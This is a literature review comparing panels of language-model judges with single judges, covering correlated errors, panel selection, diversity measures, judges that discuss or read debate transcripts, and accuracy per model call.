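The majority was wrong on 280 MNLI items. No judge was right on 51 of them, and on the other 229 at least one judge was right but outvoted. A more basic obstacle is that fixed weights can correct those 229 errors only if the same few judges are right each time. Otherwise, the rule would have to choose which judge to rely on for each item.

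Kohli goes too far, though, in saying that no weighting scheme can overcome the correlation, because the 11% is a limit only on the methods he tried. Giving the best judge all the weight is also a weighting scheme, and it would close 46% of the gap on SNLI, 33% on AlphaNLI and 41% on RewardBench.

*CARE* (2026) describes a method for modeling the errors that judges share. The method assumes that judges' scores reflect both the quality of an answer and hidden factors, such as length or style, that affect several judges at once, and it tries to separate the two. Kohli cites an error reduction of up to 25% from this approach, but he doubts that it can overcome the limit he found, because judges from different families are almost as strongly correlated as judges from the same family.

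That objection seems weak, since models from different families can share a bias toward long answers, and Kohli did not run the method on his data. A better reason for caution is that the four baselines *CARE* lists are all other ways to combine the same votes, such as averaging. Beating them doesn't show that the weighted panel would beat its best member.

### Which models make the same mistakes

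*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards to measure how often each pair of models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if models chose randomly among the wrong options. Among 349 models on the other, it was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

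Models shared more errors when they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies, which is a problem for panels built from the strongest models available.

Models with different brand names may still be much the same. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. A panel with both would in effect give one judge two votes.

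Kohli's results are similar. The average error correlation on MNLI was about 0.44 for two judges from the same family and 0.39 for two from different families. The three most strongly correlated pairs were all from different families, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro highest at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each family left a panel of seven with 1.93 effective votes, fewer than the original panel of nine had.

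Copies of one model make an even worse panel. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) found that the average correlation on mathematics and science questions was 0.68 for repeated samples from one model, 0.52 for Qwen models of different sizes and 0.47 for models from different families. Using different models, even from the same company, therefore gave most of the benefit of a mixed panel.

Changing the prompt or the sampling temperature did not make Kohli's judges more independent. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and raising the temperature all left the effective number of votes between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the error correlation from 0.39 to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%. This does not show that reasoning generally makes judges more alike. The correct answer in this test was what most people said about two sentences,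 and several models that reason carefully may depart from everyday usage in the same way.

Even a different kind of judge may not help. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even at high reasoning effort, and passing cases from one kind of judge to the other gained little. One possible reason is that the human raters followed unwritten conventions. If so, some of the shared errors occurred because neither kind of judge knew those conventions.

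### Choosing five judges out of thirty-two

Li and colleagues gave Kohli's three sentence datasets to 32 newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They also tried every panel of five or seven models. The last two columns of the table show the panel of the five most accurate models and the most accurate panel they found by replacing at most two of those five.

| Dataset | Average judge | Best judge | All 32 | Five most accurate | After up to two swaps |
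|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 66.0% | 72.0% | 68.6% | 73.3% | 74.3% |
| SNLI | 81.2% | 85.3% | 86.5% | 86.9% | 88.4% |
| AlphaNLI | 90.6% | 93.5% | 93.0% | 93.8% | 94.6% |

The full panel beat the average judge on every dataset but beat the best judge only on SNLI. A panel of the five most accurate models beat the best judge on all three datasets, by 0.3 to 1.6 points. Kohli's finding that the best judge matches or beats the panel therefore depends on which models are on the panel.

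The swaps brought in surprisingly weak models. On SNLI, the five most accurate models were Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 5, Qwen3.7-plus, Qwen3.8-max and GLM-5.1. The best pair of swaps replaced Claude Opus 5 and Qwen3.8-max with GPT-5.4, which ranked 21st, and DeepSeek V3.2, which ranked last of the 32. The strong models mostly make the same mistakes, so a fifth one seldom changes the panel's verdict. A weaker model can help more if it is right on some items that the others get wrong.

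Li and colleagues also looked for swaps that made the panel as diverse as possible while still raising its accuracy. They tested two panel sizes on each of four datasets, the fourth being comments labelled for toxicity. In all eight cases, such a swap raised their measure of diversity by 25% to 56% and accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points.

These accuracy gains are probably too optimistic, because the researchers chose the panels and scored them on the same items. There are 3,645 ways to replace one or two members of a five-judge panel, and some of them will look good by luck. A gain of 1.5 points is 15 verdicts out of 1,000. In a later round with six different models and about 1,500 items per dataset, the swaps chosen for diversity raised accuracy by 0.03 to 0.26 points, or about four verdicts at most. The scores of the best judge and the top five are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers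 picked those judges using the same items.

### Why one panel has several effective sizes

The 32 judges were worth about two votes when their answers were scored as right or wrong, but between 4.2 and 6.5 by Li and colleagues' measure of diversity. That measure compares each judge's labels with the full mix of labels people gave, then uses much the same formula as the effective number of votes, except that it squares each correlation.

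Squaring the correlations between judges makes a panel look larger. If every pair of 32 judges had a correlation of 0.45, the ordinary formula would give 2.1 effective votes. Using the square of 0.45, about 0.2, would raise that to 4.4.

Squaring also hides whether two judges tend to make the same mistake or opposite ones. Suppose two panels of four judges label items on which people split evenly between two labels. In the first panel, the judges form two pairs, and the judges in each pair always choose the same label. In the second, the judges in each pair always choose opposite labels. The two panels are equally diverse by this measure, but only the second always reproduces the even split, because the votes within each pair cancel out.

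A diverse panel is not always a good one. On MNLI, more diverse panels nearly always came closer to the mix of human labels, with rank correlations of at least 0.96 at the panel sizes reported. On AlphaNLI, the correlations were only 0.22 to 0.42, mainly because the individual members of some diverse panels were further from the human labels. For judging debates, where a verdict is right or wrong, the count of about two votes is more relevant than these correlations.

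The diversity measure is still useful for comparing panels of the same size. By this measure, nine judges from nine different companies were hardly more diverse than nine drawn at random. Their typical score was the same on MNLI and about 0.1 higher on the other two datasets, where the randomly drawn panels scored roughly 4.5.

### Steadier verdicts are not always better ones

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares two panels of three judges with the best member of each, measuring consistency rather than accuracy. Each judge compared every pair among six answers to a question twice, once in each order. The table shows the share of pairs on which the two verdicts contradicted each other. The easy sets contained answers from models of very different ability, and the hard sets contained six answers from one model.

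| Panel | Answers | Best member | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-235B | Easy | 7.2% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-235B | Hard | 25.0% | 24.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek V3.1 | Easy | 13.3% | 11.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek V3.1 | Hard | 41.5% | 40.0% |

Each panel was more consistent than its best member, though only slightly on hard answers. The panel of weaker models was still much less consistent than Gemini 2.5 Pro alone.

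Feng and colleagues argue that consistency can be used as a proxy for accuracy. A judge that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A must be wrong about at least one of the three pairs, so its contradictions set a minimum number of errors. Across 13 single judges, those with more contradictions tended to make more errors on labelled pairs, with rank correlations of almost 0.9.

The correlation between consistency and accuracy may not carry over from single judges to panels. It could arise only because strong models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate than weak ones. Voting reduces chance reversals even if it doesn't correct mistakes the judges share. For example, three judges that always preferred the longer answer would never contradict themselves, but they would be wrong whenever the shorter answer was correct.

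### Judges that solve the problem first

Liu reports the most favourable results for mixed panels, but the models on his panel didn't read the solutions they were choosing between. Qwen3-235B wrote 12 solutions to each problem, and the panel's task was to select a correct one. DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 each solved the problem once, independently, and the panel chose the solution whose final answer matched the most of their three answers.

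| Way of choosing | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonest answer among the 12 | 95.2% | 36.7% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-235B scores its own solutions | 93.2% | 30.0% | 33.3% | 26.3% |
| Best of four trained scorers | 95.6% | 56.7% | 36.7% | 32.3% |
| Agreement with the panel | 96.6% | 56.7% | 40.0% | 35.9% |
| Perfect choice | 98.6% | 56.7% | 43.3% | 53.0% |

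The trained scorers included two process reward models, and the panel beat both on MATH-500. The panel's lead over the best scorer was not statistically significant on MATH-500 or GPQA. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so a difference of 20 percentage points there is six problems.

In this study, the error correlation between models of different families was 0.47, higher than in Kohli's panel. Voting still worked because wrong answers to an open question tend to differ. Suppose four models work out the price of the coat and get 75, 75, 80 and 100 euros. The right answer, 75, wins with only half the votes. But when four judges vote on whether to accept a solution, two who wrongly accept it cast the same vote, and the result is a tie.

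The format of the questions matters for the same reason. When all four of Liu's models (the three panel members and Qwen3-235B) answered problems directly, they were unanimous on 85% of MATH-500 and right on 99.5% of those problems. On MMLU-Pro, where a wrong answer must be one of a few listed options, they were unanimous on 48% of the questions and right on only 70.2% of those. Errors can vary even less when judges rule only "correct" or "incorrect", because all the judges who are wrong give the same ruling.

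Models also share some errors on open questions. On six of the 198 GPQA questions, all four models gave the same answer and were marked wrong. Two of those answers were correct but in the wrong format. On one of the other questions, every model gave an energy as 1,900 kilojoules per mole, where the answer key had the same quantity per gram.

The panel succeeded partly because its members were good at the problems. When the four models answered AIME 2024 directly, they got 70.0% of the problems right, although Qwen3-235B had produced a correct solution to only 56.7% in 12 attempts. Liu tried to separate skill from diversity by comparing mixed panels with repeated samples from the same models. The gain from mixing was 12.5 to 16.7 points on AIME 2024, but only −0.8 to 3.6 points on AIME 2025 and GPQA.

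The study also lacks the most important comparison for judging, in which a strong outside model reads the 12 solutions and chooses among them. The single judge was Qwen3-235B, grading its own work. Liu concedes that a more elaborate judge might narrow the gap.

The design suggests having debate judges work out their own answers before they read the speeches, so that the same speech can't mislead them all. But the judges would have to be able to solve the problem, and people use debate largely for problems that the judge can't solve.

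Liu's cheaper version of the panel could be adapted in a similar way. Two models answered every problem, and the other two joined only when the first two disagreed. On MATH-500, this averaged 2.2 calls per problem and was as accurate as asking all four models. It saves money when the first two models agree, but it accepts any error they share.

### The average judge or the best one

Verga and colleagues reported results for each member of their panel separately, and the panel's lead over its best member was small or absent on the grading tasks. Kohli wrongly says that they compared the panel with the average judge, which would explain why their panel looked so much better than his. The two studies disagree less than their headlines suggest, because both found that a panel does better than a typical member and about as well as, or somewhat worse than, its best one, except in ranking chatbots.

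A fair comparison depends on what the developer knows beforehand. A developer with no labelled examples can only choose a judge by reputation, which is a poor guide, so a panel is a good way to reduce the risk of a bad choice. GPT-4 was the standard choice in 2024 but was the worst of the four on Natural Questions. In the study by Li and colleagues, Grok 4.6 was the most accurate of the 32 judges on AlphaNLI, at 93.5%, and the least accurate on MNLI, at 59.7%. A developer who chose it for its AlphaNLI score would have done almost 9 points worse on MNLI than the full panel.

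A modest number of labels changes this. Suppose one judge is 5 points more accurate than another, and exactly one of the two is right on 20% of the items. With *n* labelled items, the standard error of the measured difference is

√((0.20 − 0.05²) / *n*).

With 100 labels that is 4.4 points, and the better judge comes out ahead about 87% of the time. With 400 labels it is 2.2 points, and the better judge's chance rises to about 99%. If the judges are only 1 point apart, the better one comes out ahead just 67% of the time even with 400 labels, but then the wrong choice is only 1 point worse. The same reasoning applies to more than two candidates, though the choice is harder. A few hundred labels are usually enough to find a judge close to the best.

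Anyone who has such labels should therefore compare a panel with the best judge, chosen on one set of items and scored on another. They can use the same labels to choose the panel. Li and colleagues' results suggest that a panel of five chosen this way might score about a point higher than the best judge, but would need five times as many calls. Neither they nor Kohli tested whether one judge would improve as much if it used the same amount of compute to reason for longer.

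Debate labels are easy to get for programming problems and puzzles, where a program can check the answer. Developers most want to use debate on questions that nobody can check, and the ranking of judges could change on those questions as much as it did between AlphaNLI and MNLI. A panel is easier to justify for such questions if its members were reasonably accurate and made different mistakes on the debates that could be checked.

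## One judge compared with judges that discuss

The judges on a voting panel never see one another's reasoning. If one of three judges notices the mistake in step 2 of the coat calculation and the other two miss it, the majority accepts the price of 80 euros. In a discussion, the judge who noticed the mistake could point it out, and the others could check it. But the other two could also persuade that judge to accept the wrong price.

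### ChatEval and its roles

In *ChatEval* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2023), several copies of one model discussed which of two chatbot answers was better. Each copy played a different role and read the others' earlier messages before writing its own. After two turns each, the copies voted. The test had 80 open-ended questions, and the majority view of three human annotators counted as correct.

Discussion between two copies of ChatGPT raised accuracy from 53.8% to 60.0%. For GPT-4, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 63.8%. The test had only 80 questions, so these gains amount to five more correct verdicts for ChatGPT and two more for GPT-4. When both copies of ChatGPT had the same role, they scored 53.8%, the same as a single judge. Accuracy did not trend upward as discussions got longer.

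A second test compared the judges' ratings of dialogue replies with human ratings. With discussion, GPT-4's average rank correlation with the human ratings rose from 0.658 to 0.684, but on groundedness, the criterion closest to checking facts, it fell from 0.774 to 0.722. ChatEval's gain over the same model and prompt without discussion was 3% to 4%. Yu credits it with a gain of 10% to 16% over a single judge, but that figure comes from a comparison with another team's method.

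### Seven copies and a rule for stopping

In *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) let the discussion run longer. Most of their tasks involve choosing between two answers, and none uses debate transcripts.

1. Seven copies of one model judge the item separately and give reasons.
2. Each copy reads the others' verdicts and reasons, then judges again.
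3. The discussion ends when all seven agree, or after ten rounds, when the majority decides.

The team also gives a proof that discussion beats a vote on the first-round verdicts. In their model, each judge is unsure which interpretation of the task is correct and treats the other judges' responses as evidence about it. The proof assumes that the responses are independent once the interpretation is fixed, and that at least one first-round response reflects the correct interpretation.

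Even under that last assumption, a group can move towards the wrong answer. Suppose each response is twice as likely under the interpretation it supports as under the other one. If one judge reads the coat problem correctly and six don't, the seven responses multiply the odds of the correct interpretation by 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 1/32. The factor would be 1/128 if all seven misread it, so the one correct response helps but doesn't outweigh the other six.

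The proof has two gaps. It shows that a round with a correct response leads to a better next round than a round without one, but this doesn't imply its conclusion that accuracy rises from each round to the next. It also treats the difference between a majority's accuracy and the average judge's as negligible, but for seven independent judges who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 87% of the time.

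The experiments are therefore the better guide. The table shows the accuracy of discussion minus the accuracy of a seven-way vote, in percentage points, on the four text-only tasks.

| Model | BIG-Bench (sports) | JudgeBench | LLMBar | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | +0.3 | +2.1 | +1.0 | +1.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | −4.4 | +0.2 | +3.6 | −3.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −7.8 | −1.9 | +2.3 | +1.4 |
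| Gemini-2.0-Flash | +0.8 | +1.9 | +4.1 | +2.3 |

With the two image tasks included, discussion beat the vote in 15 of 22 comparisons, but the average gain was only 0.3 points because some of the losses were large. Gemini, the strongest model, gained from discussion on all six tasks, by 2.1 points on average. Discussion may need judges that can recognise a good argument.

By the second round on JudgeBench, the seven copies were mostly either all right or all wrong. Unanimity after discussion is therefore weaker evidence than unanimity among judges that haven't conferred, because it comes partly from the judges influencing one another.

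After every round, the stopping rule counts how many of the seven judges are correct on each item and fits a curve to those counts across the dataset. It ends the discussion once the curve has moved by less than 0.05 for two rounds in a row. Discussions ended after two to eight rounds and scored at most about one point lower than ten-round discussions.

The adaptive rule counts correct judges, so it needs the right answers and can't run on unlabelled questions. A developer could use it on labelled questions to choose a number of rounds for new ones, but even that may be unnecessary. With Gemini, a fixed three rounds came within 0.6 points of the adaptive rule, which ran for four to eight rounds, on every task.

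Hu and colleagues also tried an adversarial format with Gemini, in which debaters argue opposite sides and a judge decides. This format is closer to an AI debate than their own method is. It scored lower than a single judge on four of five tasks, including JudgeBench (60.7% against 63.7%). They suspect that giving both sides equal time gave the wrong side an equal chance to persuade the judge.

### One model in three roles

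In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) studies a simpler judging task, deciding whether a given text supports a claim. Three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat read the same claim and text, each in a different role. The skeptic looks for contradictions and gaps, the advocate accepts paraphrase and direct inference, and the domain expert checks that the text covers every part of the claim. They judge independently, then read one another's arguments and judge again, which takes six calls per claim. A verdict with two votes wins, and the skeptic has a veto only when neither verdict has two votes.

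The study compares the judges that discuss with one call to GPT-5 mini, a different model. Any difference in results could therefore come from the discussion, the model or both, which Ji calls the study's largest limitation. The table covers 1,950 claims, and half of the claims in each benchmark are supported. The last column is calculated from the published accuracy and acceptance rates.

| Benchmark | One judge | Panel | Difference | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught |
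|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VitaminC | 76.8% | 85.3% | +8.5 | 58% → 76% | 95% → 94% |
| Composed | 48.5% | 50.5% | +2.0 | 0% → 4% | 97% → 97% |
| RAGTruth | 63.8% | 65.8% | +2.0 | 84% → 77% | 44% → 55% |
| HaluEval | 82.4% | 82.9% | +0.5 | 84% → 87% | 81% → 79% |
| WiCE | 82.8% | 80.9% | −2.0 | 88% → 80% | 78% → 82% |
| SciFact | 81.3% | 76.9% | −4.4 | 70% → 63% | 93% → 91% |

Only the differences on VitaminC, Composed and SciFact are clearly larger than chance would explain. The gain on Composed has little practical value, since both systems rejected almost everything and scored about 50%, the same as guessing.

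Ji argues that discussion mostly changes how readily judges object. The results on RAGTruth and WiCE fit this well, because the panel caught more unsupported claims and also rejected more supported ones. The results on SciFact and VitaminC don't fit. On SciFact, the panel did worse on both kinds of claim. On VitaminC, it accepted 18 percentage points more of the supported claims and missed hardly any more errors. Using a better model would explain that gain more simply.

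The second round added little new content. Ji used embeddings (numerical representations of meaning) to measure how far each second-round argument was from the first-round text. The median distance was 0.068, where pure repetition scores 0. This measure may overlook short but decisive corrections, such as pointing out in the coat problem that the discount applies to the raised price rather than the original one.

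One of Ji's side experiments suggests that the discussion did matter. On WiCE, the panel scored 83.6% when its members could see the earlier discussion and 78.8% when they couldn't. Both versions used the same model, so this is the study's most direct test of discussion, although it covers only one benchmark.

The agents' stated confidence was nearly useless for finding mistakes. In the second round, its AUROC was 0.606, where 0.5 is chance. Verdicts given with a confidence of at least 0.9 were right about 58% of the time, compared with 63% for those between 0.6 and 0.7. Second-round confidence correlated much more strongly with first-round confidence (0.69) than with the truth (0.10).

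The judges in different roles also tended to make the same errors. The correlation between errors was 0.86 for the advocate and the expert and averaged 0.67 across all three pairs, which makes the panel equivalent to about 1.3 independent votes. Since two matching verdicts decide the outcome, the advocate and the expert could usually outvote the skeptic.

Rewriting the roles in the panel's prompts helped only a little. With the best rewrite, accuracy on 120 held-out claims rose from 53.3% to 59.2%, because the panel gave the right verdict on seven claims where the original panel had abstained. The panel got another 49 claims wrong under all eight versions of the prompts, including 40 supported claims that it rejected.

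### The check with a reasoning model

Ji repeated the comparison on three benchmarks with a reasoning model as the single judge. The model scored 90.9% on VitaminC, 62.4% on RAGTruth and 73.4% on WiCE. The reported differences between this model and the panel do not match the panel's scores in the main results.

| Benchmark | Reasoning judge | Panel, main results | Panel minus judge, calculated | Panel minus judge, reported |
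|---|---|---|---|---|
| VitaminC | 90.9% | 85.3% | −5.6 | −1.3 |
| RAGTruth | 62.4% | 65.8% | +3.4 | −2.3 |
| WiCE | 73.4% | 80.9% | +7.5 | −2.3 |

The reported differences are correct only if the panel scored 89.6%, 60.1% and 71.1%. These scores are close to the reasoning judge's own, so Ji may have rebuilt the panel from the reasoning model. If so, these would be the fairest comparisons in the study, and the panel would have scored slightly lower than the single judge in each. But the only change the paper describes is to the single judge, and it lists the lack of a same-model comparison as a limitation. A different set of claims or a mistake could also explain the mismatch.

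Either way, a single reasoning model beat the panel on VitaminC, the benchmark where the panel had its largest gain over GPT-5 mini. On the other two benchmarks, it is uncertain which of the two did better. The reasoning model was not always the better single judge, since it scored 9.4 points below GPT-5 mini on WiCE.

### Judges that discuss a debate they have read

Carro and colleagues tested discussion on actual debate transcripts. Their judges read a debate, gave a verdict alone, exchanged views for two rounds and then gave a final verdict. As in some of the single-judge tests, the instructions gave each judge a true or a false general belief about the topic. The panels were split as evenly as possible between the two, so judges who followed only those beliefs would be expected to score near 50%.

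Forcing three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. With seven copies that were free to disagree, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, though the drop could be due to chance. With seven judges drawn from five different models, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%.

The mixed panels did better because judges in the minority were more likely to correct a mistake than to abandon a right answer. In mixed panels of seven, judges in a mistaken minority adopted the right answer in 27.8% of cases, while judges in a correct minority gave it up in 11.1%. In panels of seven copies of one model, the figures were 8.6% and 16.5%. Discussion among the copies mostly spread the majority's view, and dissenters were less likely to join a correct majority than a wrong one.

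The team tested voting without discussion only with copies of Claude Sonnet 4, so it is unclear how much of the mixed panels' gain depended on discussion. GPT-4o was the best single judge given the same kind of beliefs, scoring 60.9% after reading the debate. The mixed panel scored 64.3%, but its members also had invented personal profiles, which the single judge lacked. Discussion didn't help human judges, who scored 63.0% after reading the debate and 62.2% after talking it over.

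### When one reader overrules the debaters

A judge can also read a discussion it took no part in and decide whether the majority was right. In *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 1,754 benchmark questions and debated them for two rounds. They ended up split two to one on 686 questions, and the dissenter was right on 175 of those.

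GPT-4o then read each of these debates in full and either kept or overturned the majority's answer. The alternative was a set of decision trees trained on features of the debate, such as how often each side endorsed the other's reasoning and whether the dissenter stuck to its answer.

| Who decides the splits | Correct minorities rescued (of 175) | Correct majorities spoiled (of 511) | Change in accuracy over all questions |
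|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o reading the debate | 70 (40%) | 94 (18%) | −1.4 points |
| Learned rule | 39 (22%) | 9 (2%) | +1.7 points |

These counts are correct only if the majority was right in all the other 511 splits. If both sides were wrong in some of them, overturning the vote there did no harm, and GPT-4o's result is better than the counts show.

He and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o shares the debaters' blind spots. The figures are at least as strong evidence that it overturned the majority too readily. Youden's J, here the share of correct minorities the judge sided with minus the share of correct majorities it overturned, is 0.22 for GPT-4o and 0.21 for the learned rule. At the thresholds they used, the two were therefore about equally good at distinguishing correct minorities from correct majorities. But the majority was right about three times as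 often as the minority, so a judge had to overturn it sparingly to fix more answers than it made wrong. Only 43% of GPT-4o's overturns were correct, compared with 81% of the rule's.

The rule also had advantages that GPT-4o lacked. The researchers trained it on labelled debates and chose a separate threshold for each dataset using the same predictions they scored. With one threshold for all datasets, the gain was 1.1 points. Eight of the rule's 22 features come from GPT-4o's assessment of the arguments, but the rule still gained 1.4 points without them.

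The learned rule was most useful in mathematics. On school-level word problems, it overturned 11 majorities and was right every time, probably because it is easy to detect in a debate when a dissenter points out an arithmetic error. On commonsense questions, three of its five overturns were correct.

A strong judge can do better when the debaters are weak. *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (2026) found that, with three debaters, letting a strong model decide the debates gave the highest accuracy on the multiple-choice tests MMLU and MMLU-Pro. The gain was smaller for stronger debaters and for legal and multi-step reasoning questions. A strong judge may know answers that weak debaters don't, so its higher accuracy is not evidence that it detects errors in their arguments.

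### A company's solve-then-debate checker

Scale, a company that sells training data, has published an account of its own system for checking expert-written answers to very hard questions. Two models first solve the problem separately. If they disagree with each other or with the proposed answer, they debate, and a third model gives the verdict. The company built two versions:

- Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 as debaters, with o3 as the judge
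- the open models Magistral Small 24B and Qwen3 32B as debaters, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 as the judge

For comparison, the company gave each debater model a single call with the largest reasoning budget available. The open version caught 82% of the wrong answers on the company's private set of more than 500 problems, while a single model caught 23%. The share of correct answers flagged as wrong also rose by an average of 29 percentage points across the datasets.

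The system therefore objects much more readily, but this probably doesn't fully explain why it catches more errors. If a judge simply objected more often at random, errors caught and false alarms would rise at the same rate. If the average 29-point rise in false alarms holds for the private set, errors caught rose twice as much there.

Such a high false alarm rate matters when most answers are right. Suppose 90 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and the system catches 82% of them but also flags 29% of the right ones, the lowest rate possible after a 29-point rise. It would raise about 74 correct alarms and 264 false ones. A company that can have experts recheck every flagged answer may accept this, but the flags would be a poor basis for an automatic reward.

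The account doesn't show how much the judge contributed, because the company didn't test o3 or the distilled Llama model alone, or the same debaters with another judge. In the closed version, some of the gain may come from o3. In the open version, the judge is much smaller than either debater, so the gain more likely comes from the debaters' own solutions. Other small distilled models made poor judges of translations and summaries, as described earlier, but this one could compare two worked solutions instead of finding the answer itself.

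The company also reports that the share of answers its final human reviewers flagged fell from 9% to 1% after it added the system. In another project, 15% of the experts writing answers used the system's feedback, and 87% of those experts corrected a wrong answer. The company reports no control group for either result, and the experts who chose to use the feedback may have been the most willing to revise.

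### Finding more errors or objecting more often

Comparing caught errors with false alarms helps show whether judges that discuss have found new evidence or are only objecting more readily. If both counts rise together, the judges may only have lowered their threshold for objecting. If they catch many more errors with few extra false alarms, they have found new evidence.

*Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest case of the second kind. Its judges looked for faulty steps in the olympiad-level written solutions of Hard2Verify rather than in debates. Three copies of gpt-oss-120b each independently listed the steps it judged faulty. A moderator, which could not see the problem or the solution, then ran a discussion and wrote up the consensus.

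Balanced F1 rose from 69.3 for the best single copy to 82.3 for the panel. The copies had missed different steps, and the precision of their alarms hardly changed when the panel combined them. With three copies of the weaker Qwen3.6-27B, the score also rose, from 60.7 to 72.5. Mixed panels of five open models scored 80.2 and 80.8, so mixing models was not necessary here.

Most of the gain came from pooling the judges' lists of flagged steps, not from the discussion that followed. Flagging every step that any judge had flagged did better than discussion in two of six panels and worse in four. A majority vote did much worse than either, because the judges seldom flagged exactly the same step. The vote caught only 38% to 63% of the faulty steps, depending on the panel.

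This helps explain why copies of one model helped one another here but did little in Ji's study. A long solution has many places where an error could be, and each copy may overlook a different place. When the copies compare one claim with one text, they all look at the same passage and tend to misread it in the same way, so they can share only their leanings when they discuss it.

Judges can also bring in new evidence if they solve the problem before they talk, as in Scale's system, or if they are different models or use different sources or tools. In a proposer-critic debate, every judge has already seen the critic's objection. Discussion can add to that objection only if a judge has noticed something the critic missed, or has checked the objection properly when the others haven't.

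### Accuracy per model call

Discussion takes a lot of compute because every judge rereads a growing record in each round. The table compares three cases in which the same model was used for the single judge and for the panel. The call counts leave out any repeats with the answers swapped.

| Model and measure | One call | Votes or pooled findings | Full discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, accuracy (Chan and colleagues) | 53.8% | not tested | 60.0% (4 calls) |
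| Gemini-2.0-Flash, JudgeBench accuracy (Hu and colleagues) | 63.7% | 66.1% (7 calls) | 68.1% (up to 77 calls) |
| gpt-oss-120B, Balanced F1 (Wang and colleagues) | 69.3 | 80.3 (4 calls) | 82.3 (about 11 calls) |

For gpt-oss-120B, three further calls added 11 points when a final judge checked and merged the three lists. The seven or so extra calls for discussion added 2 more. For Gemini, a vote added 2.4 points with six extra calls, and discussion added 1.9 with up to 70 more. In both cases, the first independent readings added the most points per call.

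A fair test of discussion compares it with a method that uses the same number of model calls. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) does this for 23 small models that answer questions rather than judge answers. Three agents debating for three rounds beat a single agent by 3.3 to 6.6 points on three of the tasks, but had no advantage over a majority vote of nine independent samples, which also takes nine calls. The debates did correct mistakes, mostly in the first exchange.

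Among small judge models, a discussion can take more model calls and still do worse than a single call to a well-chosen model. *SLMJury* (2026) reports 89.6% for its best single judge, Phi-4, practically the same for its best majority vote, and 87.0% for its best discussion, which used three copies of Qwen3-4B.

The number of calls is a poor guide to price when the models differ. For 200 solutions, Wang and colleagues paid $12.35 for the full discussion among copies of gpt-oss-120B and $6.50 for the pooled version. One call per solution to Claude Opus 4.6 cost $79.13 in total and scored lower, at 73.7. GPT-5.4 alone scored 83.9, slightly above the gpt-oss-120B panel, and adding four other models to it raised the score only to 84.4. Wang and colleagues give no price for GPT-5.4, so it is unknown how much the panel saves compared with the best single judge.

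Developers can also save money by having judges discuss only some of the items. Ji tested a program that predicts from the first verdicts whether further debate would be harmful, and it saved 24% to 45% of the tokens. The trial had only 50 items per dataset, too few to detect a small loss of accuracy.
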